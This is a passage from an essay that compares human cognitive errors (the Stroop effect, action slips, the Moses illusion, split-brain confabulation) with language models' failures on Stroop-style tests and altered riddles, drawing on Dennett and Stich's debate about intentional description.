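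### Why reading gets in the way

Stroop attributed the effect to training. The students had spent years responding to printed words in one way, by reading them. A colour may lead someone to name it, but also to admire, reach for or avoid the coloured object, so the link between a colour and its name is weaker than the link between a printed word and reading it.

A third experiment supported this explanation. Students practised naming the ink colours of conflicting words, giving 200 answers a day for eight days. Their times fell by about a third, though the words still slowed them down. They also became much slower at *reading* words in conflicting ink, though such ink had hardly slowed the first group's reading. This new interference faded quickly. After one day of reading, the time for half a sheet dropped from 34.8 seconds to 22.0.

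Most later theories keep the idea that the practised response competes with the instructed one. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) summarises an influential version from 1990, in which Jonathan Cohen and colleagues built a small neural network with one pathway for words and another for colours. They trained it more on words, which made the word pathway stronger. Extra units represented the instruction and strengthened whichever pathway the task required. When the instruction was to name the ink colour, the network did so, but it took longer because the word pathway supported a different answer.

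Psychologists call the ability to keep to a goal despite such competition cognitive control. They also distinguish several sources of conflict, and *Dissociating task, semantic, and response conflict in cognitive aging* has test items for each. Any word prompts people to read it, which conflicts with the task of naming the ink color. The word "grass" in blue ink adds a conflict in meaning, because grass is green. The word "red" in blue ink adds a response conflict if "red" is one of the answers used in the test. According to MacLeod's *The Stroop Effect*, people cannot ignore the word even when told to, and more relevant words interfere more.

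*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that the Stroop effect also depends on having learned to read. The effect is a side effect of training that is useful nearly everywhere else. In this respect it resembles a language model's errors more closely than the Müller-Lyer illusion does, since even children who had only just gained their sight saw that illusion.

### What the person's beliefs leave out

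Suppose a student sees the word "red" printed in blue ink. She wants to name the ink color, knows the rule, and can see that the ink is blue. From this we can predict that she will say "blue", and she nearly always does. But we cannot predict that she will take longer than she would to name the color of a blue square. Nor can we predict that she would find it easy to read the word aloud despite the blue ink, because both instructions are equally clear and she is equally willing to follow either.

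Dennett's repairs don't explain the participant's delay. She has not misunderstood the rule, because she goes on to name the other inks correctly. If she secretly wanted to read the words, she could read them and finish sooner. The delay is a leak because we can't explain it without mentioning how her years of practice at reading interfere with following the instruction.

This leak is easy to tolerate, though. Ordinary intentional descriptions predict what someone will say, not whether she will take 600 or 700 milliseconds to say it, so the delay doesn't contradict them. The errors do, but they are rare. In the data that Hou and colleagues used, people gave the word instead of the ink color in 4.2% of trials where the two conflicted.

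The errors can also support the rest of the description. A student who blurts "red" and then says "no, blue" shows that she still intends to name the ink color. If she read the words on the rest of the sheet without noticing, we would say she had forgotten the task.

### Models facing a single conflict

Researchers have adapted the Stroop task for models in two main ways, one of which uses only text. Hou and colleagues gave 54 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) a colour word and a written label in place of the ink colour. The models had to give the label and ignore the word. When the two conflicted, the models gave the word 37.6% of the time.

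The other way is to show coloured words to vision-language models. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 of them on Stroop pictures and related tasks. In one related task, the model had to identify the object in a photograph of a tennis racket labelled "skateboard".

Some researchers also use the flanker task, in which people respond to the middle symbol in a row and ignore its neighbours. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used a text version that assigned the letters X and C to one key and B and V to another. In "XXCXX", all the letters are assigned to the same key, but in "BBCBB" the neighbours are assigned to the wrong one.

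| Test | Who took it | Accuracy without conflict | Accuracy with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Stroop task (Hou and colleagues) | 521 people | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| Stroop task in text (Hou and colleagues) | 54 language models | 92.6% | 55.5% |
| Stroop pictures and related tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 47 vision-language models | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Flanker task in text (*Strong Memory, Weak Control*) | Language models | nearly 100% | about 40–60% |

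Conflict lowers accuracy in all four rows, but far more in the models than in people. The flanker scores are hard to interpret because a model that pressed one of the two keys at random would be right half the time. The flankers may sometimes have misled the models, or the models may have been guessing.

The effect of conflict depends heavily on a model's size. Among the nine models in Hou and colleagues' study with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict raised the error rate by only about 4 percentage points more than it did in people. With so few models, the real difference could be zero. The comparison is also rough because the people took the ordinary Stroop task, not the text version.

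### Longer lists

In the test that attracted the most press coverage, Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pictures of lists of one to forty words and asked them either to read the words or to name the ink colors. PNAS Nexus's news release, *AI fails classic attention test*, gives the results for lists in which no word matched its ink color. GPT-4o named 91% of the colors correctly with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was steady up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. When a list mixed matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones fell to almost zero.

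Stroop's students named the ink colors of a hundred words per sheet and left errors in fewer than 1% of their answers. They slowed down but kept doing the task.

*Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models were nearly perfect at naming the colours of strings of X's, so neither colour vision nor the length of the list explains their collapse on the conflicting lists. There, they reverted to reading the words instead of naming the colours. When the researchers showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten conflicting words without any instructions, it recognised the Stroop task and listed the word and colour pairs, but still got three of the ten wrong.

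*AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* (Allan, 2026) reports that after the study came out in June 2026, some critics complained that its models were out of date. The researchers had also tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025, with similar results. Those models are now old too, and Patel told Dolan that with more training data, language models could probably handle longer lists reliably. The figures are therefore better evidence of how this kind of failure happens than of how often a current model would fail.

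### What can stand in for delay

Psychologists are mostly interested in reaction times in the Stroop task, but most tests of models record only accuracy, with good reason. A language model that answers immediately does roughly the same amount of computation before its first token whether or not the word matches the ink color, so the conflict has to show up in something other than response time.

This makes the comparison in the table less fair than it looks. A person who meets a conflict can take another tenth of a second and get the answer right, but a model that has to answer at once can't take longer to be more accurate. Wang and colleagues note that people too do worse than chance when they have very little time to process a difficult conflict, because the misleading response comes first. A rushed person may therefore be a better match for such a model than a person with unlimited time.

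The probability that a model assigns to the correct answer can serve as a substitute for delay. It can show that conflict has made a model less confident in "blue" even when the model still answers "blue". *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this measure to score 13 open models on pictures of two coloured words. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) applies the idea to text, with prompts that give a familiar word a new meaning. It measures interference from the old meaning in units of log probability, each equal to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. OLMo-1B, a small model, showed interference on 95% of the items. Across all the models, interference averaged 3.15 when the prompt presented the new meaning as a rule in a game and 1.75 when it came in a technical document.

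For models that reason before they answer, the length of the reasoning is closer to reaction time. The psychologist Calvin Lai used it in a version of the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words more slowly when the required pairings go against their associations. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) reports that reasoning models go through more steps before answering when the material contradicts a common stereotype than when it fits one. The extra reasoning may be a sign of conflict, but it could also arise because developers train models to be careful about prejudice. The Stroop task would avoid this problem. One could compare how many tokens a model writes before naming the ink color when "red" is printed in blue and when it is printed in red.

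Wang and colleagues use the number of parameters as a substitute for time to respond. Larger models handled conflict better, much as people do when they have more time, except on the hardest conflicts, where larger models fell below chance while smaller ones stayed at chance. This suggests that the larger models had learned enough to be biased toward the wrong response. But a larger model is a different system with different training, so comparing it with a smaller one is more like comparing an adult with a child than like giving the child more time.

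### Competition, encoding or a lost instruction

A model might choose the word over the ink because its visual encoder captures words better than colours. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports clear evidence of this in CLIP, a system that scores how well a caption fits a picture. When the word and ink conflicted, CLIP chose the correct caption for the word 97.8% of the time and for the ink colour about 20% of the time. When the researchers scrambled the letters into a nonsense word, CLIP chose the correct ink colour about 78% of the time.

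Teker and colleagues then examined the list of numbers that CLIP uses to encode each picture. Changing the word altered these numbers more than changing the ink did. The researchers could also reliably change CLIP's choice of caption by shifting the numbers in a direction associated with a word, while shifts associated with a colour had much less effect. CLIP returns the best-scoring caption and doesn't carry out instructions, so in CLIP, at least, the bias comes from the encoding and not from a failure to keep track of a task.

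But encoding can't be the whole explanation in models that answer questions. Teker and colleagues tested one, Qwen2-VL, on the same conflicting pictures with different instructions. When the prompt told it to ignore the written word and give only the ink colour, it was right 31% of the time. A shorter prompt that asked for the ink colour without mentioning the written word raised this to 60%. With other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. The pictures were the same each time, so encoding must have preserved the information about colour. The text version of the task, which uses no pictures, also produced a large effect.

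Reading interferes with naming ink colours because people are more practised at reading. But in Hou and colleagues' test, both the word and the colour label were text, so a model had no obvious reason to be more practised with one than the other. When it gave the wrong one, it may have misunderstood which one the prompt called for. That would be an ordinary mistake about the task, with only a superficial resemblance to the Stroop effect.

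The picture tests are closer to the human case. Like people, the models have had far more training in reading words than in naming inks, and both do much better when the letters don't form a word. GPT-4o got 91% right on a list of five words, and it seems reasonable to describe it in that test as trying to name the inks and sometimes giving in to the stronger habit of reading. Its error rate was close to the 7.5% that Hou and colleagues report for people, though people can usually catch their errors.

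On a list of forty words, "it is reading the words" predicts GPT-4o's answers better than "it is naming the inks", although the user's request has not changed. If the model has changed its goal, nothing in the request explains why forty words should have that effect when five did not. The instruction seems to have stopped controlling the answers, and we have to explain that by how the model works. Patel argues that transformers have no mechanism that enforces a rule from the start, so the instruction only ever acts as a soft constraint on reading.

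Healthy people rarely lose an instruction in this way. The nearest human case may be damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, people with this damage tend to fall back on frequent actions and neglect instructions. The Stroop effect in healthy people is therefore a good precedent for a model's occasional errors on short lists, but a poor one for its collapse on long lists.

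Researchers could test more directly whether the model lost the instruction by looking at where in the list its errors fall. If each word interferes separately with naming its ink color, the errors should be scattered, but if the model loses the instruction, there should be a point after which it mostly reads the words instead. Researchers could also show the same forty words and repeat the instruction before each answer. If accuracy recovered, that would indicate that the model can resolve each conflict but has trouble keeping to the task.

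Some models can already avoid the collapse by writing a program to find the colours, and Patel told Dolan that they tend to get everything right when they do. Patel regards this as cheating, like a person blurring her vision so that she can't read the words. It does defeat the purpose of the test if that is to measure control over reading. But a person who blurs her vision to avoid reading the words plainly wants to name the ink colours, and a model that writes code to find the colours gives us more reason to attribute that aim to it than a model that recites the words. Patel also says that some of the models are inconsistent about using code, so knowing that a model had this aim would not let us predict whether it would write code or recite the words.

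## Everyday slips, wrong change and the Moses question

Stroop designed his sheets of words to cause errors, but in everyday life people do things they didn't mean to do without any such prompting. A man who accidentally pours orange juice into his coffee knows which carton is which and wants milk, so we would predict from his beliefs and desires that he will pick up the milk. He picks up the juice instead, but such slips are so common that nobody who sees this one wonders whether he has beliefs.

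### Slips of action

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as the error of doing something one did not intend to do. A woman who misses her train because she misread the timetable has made a mistake but not a slip, because she left home when she intended to.

Norman explained slips with a theory of how intentions lead to movements. Its basic unit is the schema, a stored pattern for carrying out an activity. Deciding to make coffee activates a parent schema for the whole job, which then activates child schemas for steps such as filling the kettle. Each schema has a level of activation and a set of conditions that trigger it. Several schemas can be active at once, so a person can intend one action while the schema for another controls what they do.

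Norman sorted slips by where they arise in this process. The table adds an everyday example of each kind.

| Where the error arises | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | Mode errors, description errors | Typing a password with caps lock on |
| Activating schemas | Capture errors, activation by something seen or by an association, loss of intention, steps in the wrong order | Walking into a room and forgetting why |
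| Triggering schemas | Spoonerisms, blends, intruding thoughts, acting too early | Saying "a blushing crow" for "a crushing blow" |

The orange juice slip is a description error, which UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) explains as the right action on the wrong object. In a capture error, a person absent-mindedly switches from what she is doing to something similar that she does more often or has learned better. In one of UXmatters' examples, a person sets out for the first day of a new job and finds herself halfway to her old workplace. In another, a person who has spent an hour editing a document clicks "Yes" without thinking when the program asks whether to close it without saving.

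Much of the evidence about slips comes from diaries, a method that the British psychologist James Reason did a lot to establish. *Detection of Everyday Errors* uses nearly 600 slips and mistakes from a diary study, from clumsy movements to memory lapses and errors of judgement, to classify how people realise that they have gone wrong. We can't use diaries to estimate how likely an action is to go wrong, because nobody writes down all the actions that went right. Diaries also leave out every slip that the diarist never noticed, so they probably make people look better at catching their errors than they are.

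People are more likely to slip when a preoccupation takes up their limited attention at a critical point in a sequence of actions, according to *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of Reason's book *The Human Contribution*. Tiredness, fear, heat and noise also make errors more likely, though people slip without them too. According to the chapter, the situation is at least as important as the person's state of mind.

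The new employee's slip does very little to undermine an intentional description of her. She would tell anyone who asked that she has changed jobs. When she notices where she is, she will swear and turn round, as we would expect from her beliefs and her wish to arrive on time. We need habit only to explain the detour. If she parked, went in and worked at her old desk until five, we would have to describe her very differently.

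### The boy at the lemonade stand

Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as rational, but people who slip or miscalculate are not behaving rationally. Stich (2011) develops this objection in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (first published in 1981) with the example of a neighbourhood boy at a lemonade stand who gives two cents too little change.

Dennett usually explains such errors by changing the information or goals we ascribe. Here, that would mean supposing that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat his customer. Stich says nobody would think of either explanation first, and that we would assume the boy isn't yet very good at sums.

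This is a problem for Dennett because an intentional system, as he defined it, has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, needs and history. It also has the desires it ought to have, and it does whatever would be rational given those beliefs and desires. Stich takes this to mean that it believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, so it could not get a subtraction wrong.

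Stich gives other examples of ordinary failings that an ideally rational system could not have. An astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he miscalculated by hand or forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. A man who knows chocolate gives him a week of painful hives buys a bar and eats it. We describe each other like this all the time. If we stopped, we could hardly blame or excuse anyone, and psychologists who study bad reasoning would have nothing coherent to study.

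Dennett accepted part of this, writing that the assumptions behind intentional explanation put the prediction of lapses "in principle beyond its scope". He regarded a chess player's remark such as "You watch! He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen" as a loose generalisation about human frailty, which would become a prediction from the design or physical stance if anyone supported it rigorously.

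### The hard line and the soft line

Stich finds two defences in Dennett's writings. One, the "hard line", is to keep the ideal of perfect rationality and play down the cases where people fall short of it. For example, Dennett wrote that there is no coherent intentional description of a person who sincerely says contradictory things. Stich replies that this is true by definition if "intentional" means "ideally rational" and plainly false if the word has its ordinary meaning. We can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance.

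Dennett also hinted that natural selection keeps the gap small, because creatures with false beliefs tend to die. But selection favours useful beliefs, which are not always true. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids every similar food will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous. Where food is plentiful, it may still outlive a more careful reasoner.

The "soft line" allows for imperfect systems and tries to find out how each one is imperfect. Dennett sketched how this might work. For a system S, let T be the set of steps by which S gets from one belief to another:

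if S believes p, and T contains a step from p to q, then S also believes q

An ideally rational system would have every valid step in its T, but a real person has fewer, and an observer could in principle work out which ones. For instance, Stich's astronaut failed to take the step from "there is an asteroid nearby" to "I must correct for its gravity".

Dennett was uneasy about this proposal because he saw no principled limit on how much error to allow. He compared setting one to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with no more than *k* illegal moves would count as legal. In a later essay he was more relaxed, granting that we learn many generalisations about how people actually think, but he insisted that we add them to a basic framework of rationality.

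Dennett answered Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). He denied that being rational means believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, and he asked what the boy at the lemonade stand believes. The boy presumably believes he has given the right change, but Dennett thought there may be no fact of the matter about whether he also believes that a particular subtraction comes out two cents lower than it does, or that the coins in his hand are worth more than they are. When someone's thinking goes wrong, we can say less precisely what he believes.

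This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Dennett's ideal is impossibly strict, and it also applies to language models. A model that counts two r's in "strawberry" need not have any definite false belief about where they are. But it doesn't justify Dennett's account of what people do when a prediction fails. We can explain the wrong change well by saying "He's not very good at sums yet", without deciding which false belief the boy had.

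### Errors we can imagine making

Stich prefers the soft line, but wants to drop the ideal of rationality from it. He thinks we judge other people's thinking by comparing it with our own. He calls this "Protagorean parochialism", after the Greek philosopher Protagoras, who said that man is the measure of all things.

Stich invents two factory workers to show the difference. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger. But nobody could have known of the implication, because proving it required a theorem that a Cambridge professor discovered six months after the accident. An ideally rational Oscar would have seen the danger, but no sensible person would blame the real Oscar for missing it.

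Otto has an easier job. He only has to memorise some rules, including one to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. He can't excuse himself by claiming that he was alert, noticed the light and remembered the rule, but somehow didn't think of evacuating anyone. We would suspect he had been asleep or had some sinister motive. If we found neither, we would have to call him irrational in a way we can't imagine being ourselves. Stich thinks this is where it becomes difficult to describe someone in terms of beliefs and desires.

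Stich thinks the number of errors matters as well as their kind. If someone makes a huge number of mistakes and ends up with many bizarre beliefs, we become increasingly reluctant to ascribe any beliefs to him.

Stich explains this by what we mean when we ascribe a belief. To say that someone believes it is raining is to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would make us sincerely say "it is raining". The similarity includes what she would infer from it. If a man says that it is raining but predicts that the washing on the line will dry and the pavement will stay dry, his state is too unlike ours for "he believes it is raining" to describe it well. The boy who gives wrong change is much more like us. He will put the money in his tin, expect his customer to be satisfied, and probably be embarrassed when someone points out the error.

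If Stich is right, human error is a precedent only for mistakes that we can imagine making. We forgive those in people, so we should not treat them as decisive against a model. But a mistake that would baffle us in a person could still count against a model, because we wouldn't simply forgive it in a person either.

This test is less firm than it sounds, because what we can imagine depends on what we know. Research on slips makes even Otto easier to understand, since people do walk past notes they left for themselves by the door. A model's miscount of letters also looks less bizarre to someone who knows about tokens. A good explanation can therefore make an error familiar, but only if it lets us see how we might make the same error in the model's position. Being told only that the model's training produced the error would not help.

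### How many animals did Moses take?

One error seems to pass Stich's test easily. In 1981, the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson reported that most people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", even though they know the Bible story, in which Noah built the Ark. The effect, now called the Moses illusion, requires a plausible substitute. Moses, like Noah, is an old man from the Old Testament, but hardly anybody would be fooled if the question named Richard Nixon.

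Unlike the Müller-Lyer illusion, this is a leak. A woman who knows that Noah built the Ark and wants to answer correctly should object to the question, but she says "two". Her answer would be perfectly rational if she had noticed the wrong name and politely answered the question the speaker meant to ask. But most people who fall for the question are surprised to learn what was wrong with it.

In *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans*, Cong and Rayz describe two theories of how people understand sentences that correspond to these possibilities. According to the "good-enough" theory, people build a quick, shallow interpretation that is adequate for most purposes but may miss details. According to the "rational inference" theory, they work out what the speaker probably meant, allowing for errors. Cong and Rayz suggest that people do both, depending on the person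 and the task.

Grzankowski and colleagues report that early or smaller language models often made the same mistake about Moses and answered "two", apparently because a biblical figure, some animals and an Ark were enough to produce the usual answer. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) tested models on new questions of this type, including one about where whales have their gills, although whales have none. It also gave them new versions of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if two cleaners take two hours to clean two rooms, five cleaners will take two hours to clean five rooms, but many people answer five hours. According to the study, human-like errors on such tasks emerged in language models and then disappeared in GPT-4.

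On these tasks, the models that GPT-4 replaced resembled people most. This weakens any defence of current models that relies on the Moses illusion. It also weakens the sceptical argument that the error showed language models could only match patterns, because a later model of the same general kind did not make it.

Two systems can make the same error for different reasons. Cong and Rayz tested this with sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until you try to say what it means. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to rate the acceptability of similar sentences from 1 to 7. It gave sensible comparisons an average of 5.55, strongly illusory ones 5.50 and weakly illusory ones 5.10. People in an earlier study ranked the three in the same order, but their averages were about 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5.

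Cong and Rayz conclude that language models seem to show the good-enough processing found in people, but they found no solid evidence of rational inference in the models. The first conclusion rests partly on people's and models' ratings falling in the same order, but the gaps between the ratings suggest something less human. People rated the strongly illusory sentences about a point below the sensible ones, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two almost the same. The model may have been processing the sentences as people do when they aren't paying attention, or it may have had little sensitivity to this sort of flaw.

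### The surgeon and the cowboy

Altered riddles produce a more persistent error. In a well-known riddle, a father and son are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon about to operate on the son says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues note that models reliably give this answer. But models have also given it when the user changed the story so the *mother* died in the crash, or stressed that the surgeon was a man.

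Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this error and the Moses illusion have broadly the same explanation: the solver associates the question with a learned answer too quickly. They allow that people may be less likely to fall for this riddle.

The errors have different consequences, though. Someone who answers "two" has still said something true about the biblical story, since the question and answer are both fine if we replace "Moses" with "Noah". A model that says the surgeon is the boy's mother has given an answer that the altered story rules out, since she died in the crash. By Stich's standard the model's error is much worse, because anyone who believes a woman died in a crash will infer that she isn't about to operate. If a model doesn't make that inference, it is hard to say that it believes she died.

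A defender could reply that the model mistook the altered story for the famous one, believed that the father had died, and reasoned correctly from there. Or perhaps it assumed that the user had misremembered the riddle and answered the original without saying so. Either reply would again explain the answer by what the model believed, and asking the model who died could test both. If it correctly says that the mother died and then, in the next sentence, makes her the surgeon, neither reply explains the answer well.

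The problem extends beyond puzzles about surgeons. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven leading models on logic puzzles. The models were nearly perfect on the original versions but did significantly worse than people on altered ones, where they confidently reproduced memorised solutions or gave reasons that no longer fitted the puzzle.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison with people. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. One original is about a cowboy who rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. In another altered riddle, the reader has to say what acts like a cat, looks like a cat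 and is called a cat.

The researchers asked each of nine models all 60 questions ten times, always in a separate conversation, and requested one answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also had 100 adults each write answers to six of the questions. The scoring was generous enough that a model could say the horse was called Sunday and still be marked correct, as long as it accepted that the cowboy left on a Monday.

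| Solver | Originals recalled nearly word for word | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| All nine models | – | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | – | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the original riddles hard and the altered ones easy, while every model did better on the originals. Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from answering as if there were a trick. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the nine models on the original riddles and lowest on the altered ones.

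### Too fast or too well learned?

The claim that both errors come from matching a question too fast to a learned answer is partly about learning and partly about speed. Fascendini and colleagues provide some evidence about learning. They tested how well each model had memorized the original riddles by giving it the first 40% of each one and asking it to continue word for word. When a model had memorized a riddle better, it was more likely to solve the original but less likely to answer the altered version correctly.

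The second effect was fairly small. Each increase of one standard deviation in how well a model recalled a riddle's wording multiplied its odds of answering the altered version correctly by 0.76. That would lower a model's accuracy from 50% to about 43%. Across the nine models, accuracy was 34 points lower on the altered riddles than on the originals. Memory for a riddle's wording is only a rough guide to memory for its answer, so the true effect may be larger. But the models may also have learned that questions of this sort contain a trick, and so would answer as if there were one even in a riddle they had never seen.

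Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many of the original riddles nearly word for word as Claude Opus 4.6 did and still answered 86% of the altered versions correctly. The researchers judged that Gemini looked for a trick in about 3% of the altered riddles, compared with 78% for Claude.

The experiment can't show whether the models erred because they answered too fast. None of them used extended reasoning, whereas the people had no time limit. An obvious next step is to repeat the test with extended reasoning. If the errors disappeared, we could compare the models to people who blurt out an answer. If the models still said that the dead woman was the surgeon after reasoning at length, haste would be a poor explanation. There is already some evidence for haste, since Cappelen and Dever got ChatGPT to solve their altered riddle about the farmer by telling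 it to read carefully.

Another difference matters more for the comparison with Moses: most of the people, unlike the models, probably had no learned answer to match a question to. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, and their participants solved only half of the originals. The Moses illusion is striking because it catches people who know the story. To test whether people make the models' error, researchers would need participants who know the riddles as well as the models do. They could teach volunteers 15 of the riddles until they could recite them, wait a month, and then give them altered versions of all 30. If Grzankowski and colleagues are right about the shared cause, the volunteers should do worse on the altered versions of the 15 they had learned.

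If language models give the familiar answer to an altered riddle, they make a capture error, much like someone who drives to her old workplace out of habit. Norman's category seems to fit the altered riddles better than the Moses illusion does, because in both cases a well-learned sequence takes over where the new one should diverge. The driver notices her mistake when she sees the wrong street. A model that has named a dead woman as the surgeon still has the whole story in front of it, so we can test whether it notices its mistake when the user says only, "Read that again."

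Even with these reservations, the people in the experiment adjusted their answers to whether a question needed a trick, and most of the models did not. A riddle-like question gives anyone some reason to expect a trick, since we seldom ask how a thing is possible unless it seems impossible. Fascendini and colleagues consider whether the models were making a rational bet that there was one, but answer that a solver still has to check whether the particular question needs it. The people looked for a trick in 63.3% of the real riddles and only 11.6% of the altered ones, so they were clearly responding to the content. They did have a little help, because each of them answered three riddles of each kind in one sitting and could discover that some had no trick, while the models were given each question separately.

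For Stich's purposes, the errors on altered riddles fall between the boy's and Otto's. Many of us can imagine half-listening to the surgeon story, thinking "I know this one" and giving the usual answer. It is much harder to imagine reading that a cowboy arrived on Sunday, stayed one night and left on Monday, and then giving any explanation other than that Monday follows Sunday. It is harder still to imagine getting about two-thirds of such questions wrong, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

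### Strange intelligence

Stich's test would count against any mind sufficiently unlike ours. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think we should expect capable machines to make errors we can't imagine making, and that such errors alone don't show that a machine lacks general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Because there are many of both and no neutral way to weight them, they deny that we can rank all intelligent things on one scale. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours in its behavior or its inner workings. An octopus is less familiar than a dog, and AI is the least familiar intelligence we have met so far.

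Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems differ greatly from us in their construction and history, so they probably use different methods even when they give the same answers.
2. Two methods that agree in most cases will usually break down in different ones. Flight evolved separately in several groups of animals, and the various kinds of wing have different weaknesses.
3. So even a very capable AI system will sometimes fail at things that people find obvious.
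4. So a failure of this kind is not enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence.

People have blind spots too, and our optical illusions would look ridiculous to a creature that didn't have them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that a dolphin could fault us for not communicating by echolocation. They are as cautious about a machine's successes as about its failures, because a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that the machine has the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in people.

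The argument is convincing about general intelligence, but most sceptics who point to an altered riddle have a narrower doubt, which is whether the model works out what a question says before answering it. A failure on an altered riddle is direct evidence about that ability, however well the model does at other things. The third step also has the same weakness as Cappelen and Dever's appeal to abnormal conditions, because it can excuse any error unless we say in advance which errors a system's construction makes likely.

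An intelligence can also be too strange for us to say what it believes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that we have trouble understanding even an octopus's goals, yet nobody concludes that octopuses are stupid. On Stich's account, we describe a belief by finding a sentence we would assert in a similar state. If a model's inferences differ too much from ours, no sentence will fit, even if the model is highly intelligent. So someone could accept everything Chilson and Schwitzgebel say and still doubt that "it believes the mother died" is true of a model that identifies her as the surgeon.

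The soft line lets us keep using such sentences. We could find out by experiment which steps a model takes from one belief to another, instead of asking whether it reasons as we do. We might say that Claude Opus 4.6, when it answers immediately, draws the obvious conclusions from a short story unless the story looks like a riddle. That exception is clumsy, and we know about it only because someone tested for it, but it makes the model's behaviour easier to predict. We hardly need the exception for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

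Dennett's worry about the tolerance rule then becomes practical, because each further exception makes the description less useful. Fascendini and colleagues tested only riddles and leave open whether the same thing happens with other kinds of text. One could test this by giving a model a standard rental agreement with one clause reversed and asking what the tenant has to pay. If the model reported the usual clause, the exception would have to cover any text that closely resembles a famous or common one, and we could no longer say with much confidence that the model believes what it has just read.

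## Brain damage: split brains, blindsight and denial of paralysis

Someone who drives to her old workplace by mistake soon notices, but some people with brain damage can't notice their errors. After a stroke, a woman whose left arm no longer moves may insist that she has just raised it, even when she looks at the arm. Habit and haste don't explain her error, and it is hard to say what she believes about the arm. It is also hard to say what split-brain patients believe when their left hand acts on something they say they never saw, or what people with blindsight believe when they respond correctly to things they say they can't see.

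### The shovel and the chicken shed

The corpus callosum is the thickest bundle of nerve fibres connecting the left and right hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between them. The operation, which is rare now, has little effect on everyday life. *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (Bayne, 2008) reports that patients can drive and hold down jobs, and that early researchers were baffled that they could find nothing wrong.

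To find the effects, an experimenter has to give information to only one hemisphere. When a person looks straight ahead, signals from each side of her view go to the opposite hemisphere. Each hemisphere also controls the fingers of the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. The corpus callosum normally lets the hemispheres share information. After the surgery, a picture on the patient's left reaches only her right hemisphere, so she can point to a matching object with her left hand but can't say what the picture was.

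Michael Gazzaniga, who helped to discover these effects in the 1960s, described the most famous experiment in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). He and Joseph LeDoux showed a snowstorm to a patient's right hemisphere and a bird's foot to the left one, then asked the patient to pick related pictures. The left hand chose a shovel to match the snow, and the right hand chose a chicken to match the foot. When they asked why the left hand had chosen the shovel, the left hemisphere, which had no information about the snow, answered that the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed.

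Gazzaniga called the source of such explanations the "interpreter". It seems to affect more than talk. In another experiment, people guessed whether a light would appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. It appeared at the top 80% of the time, in random order, so anyone who always guessed "top" would be right 80% of the time. People look for a pattern instead and get only 68%, which is what we would expect if they guessed "top" four times in five:

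0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

When researchers tested the hemispheres separately, the right hemisphere settled on guessing "top", as rats do. The left kept looking for a pattern, and always had a theory when someone asked it to explain its guesses.

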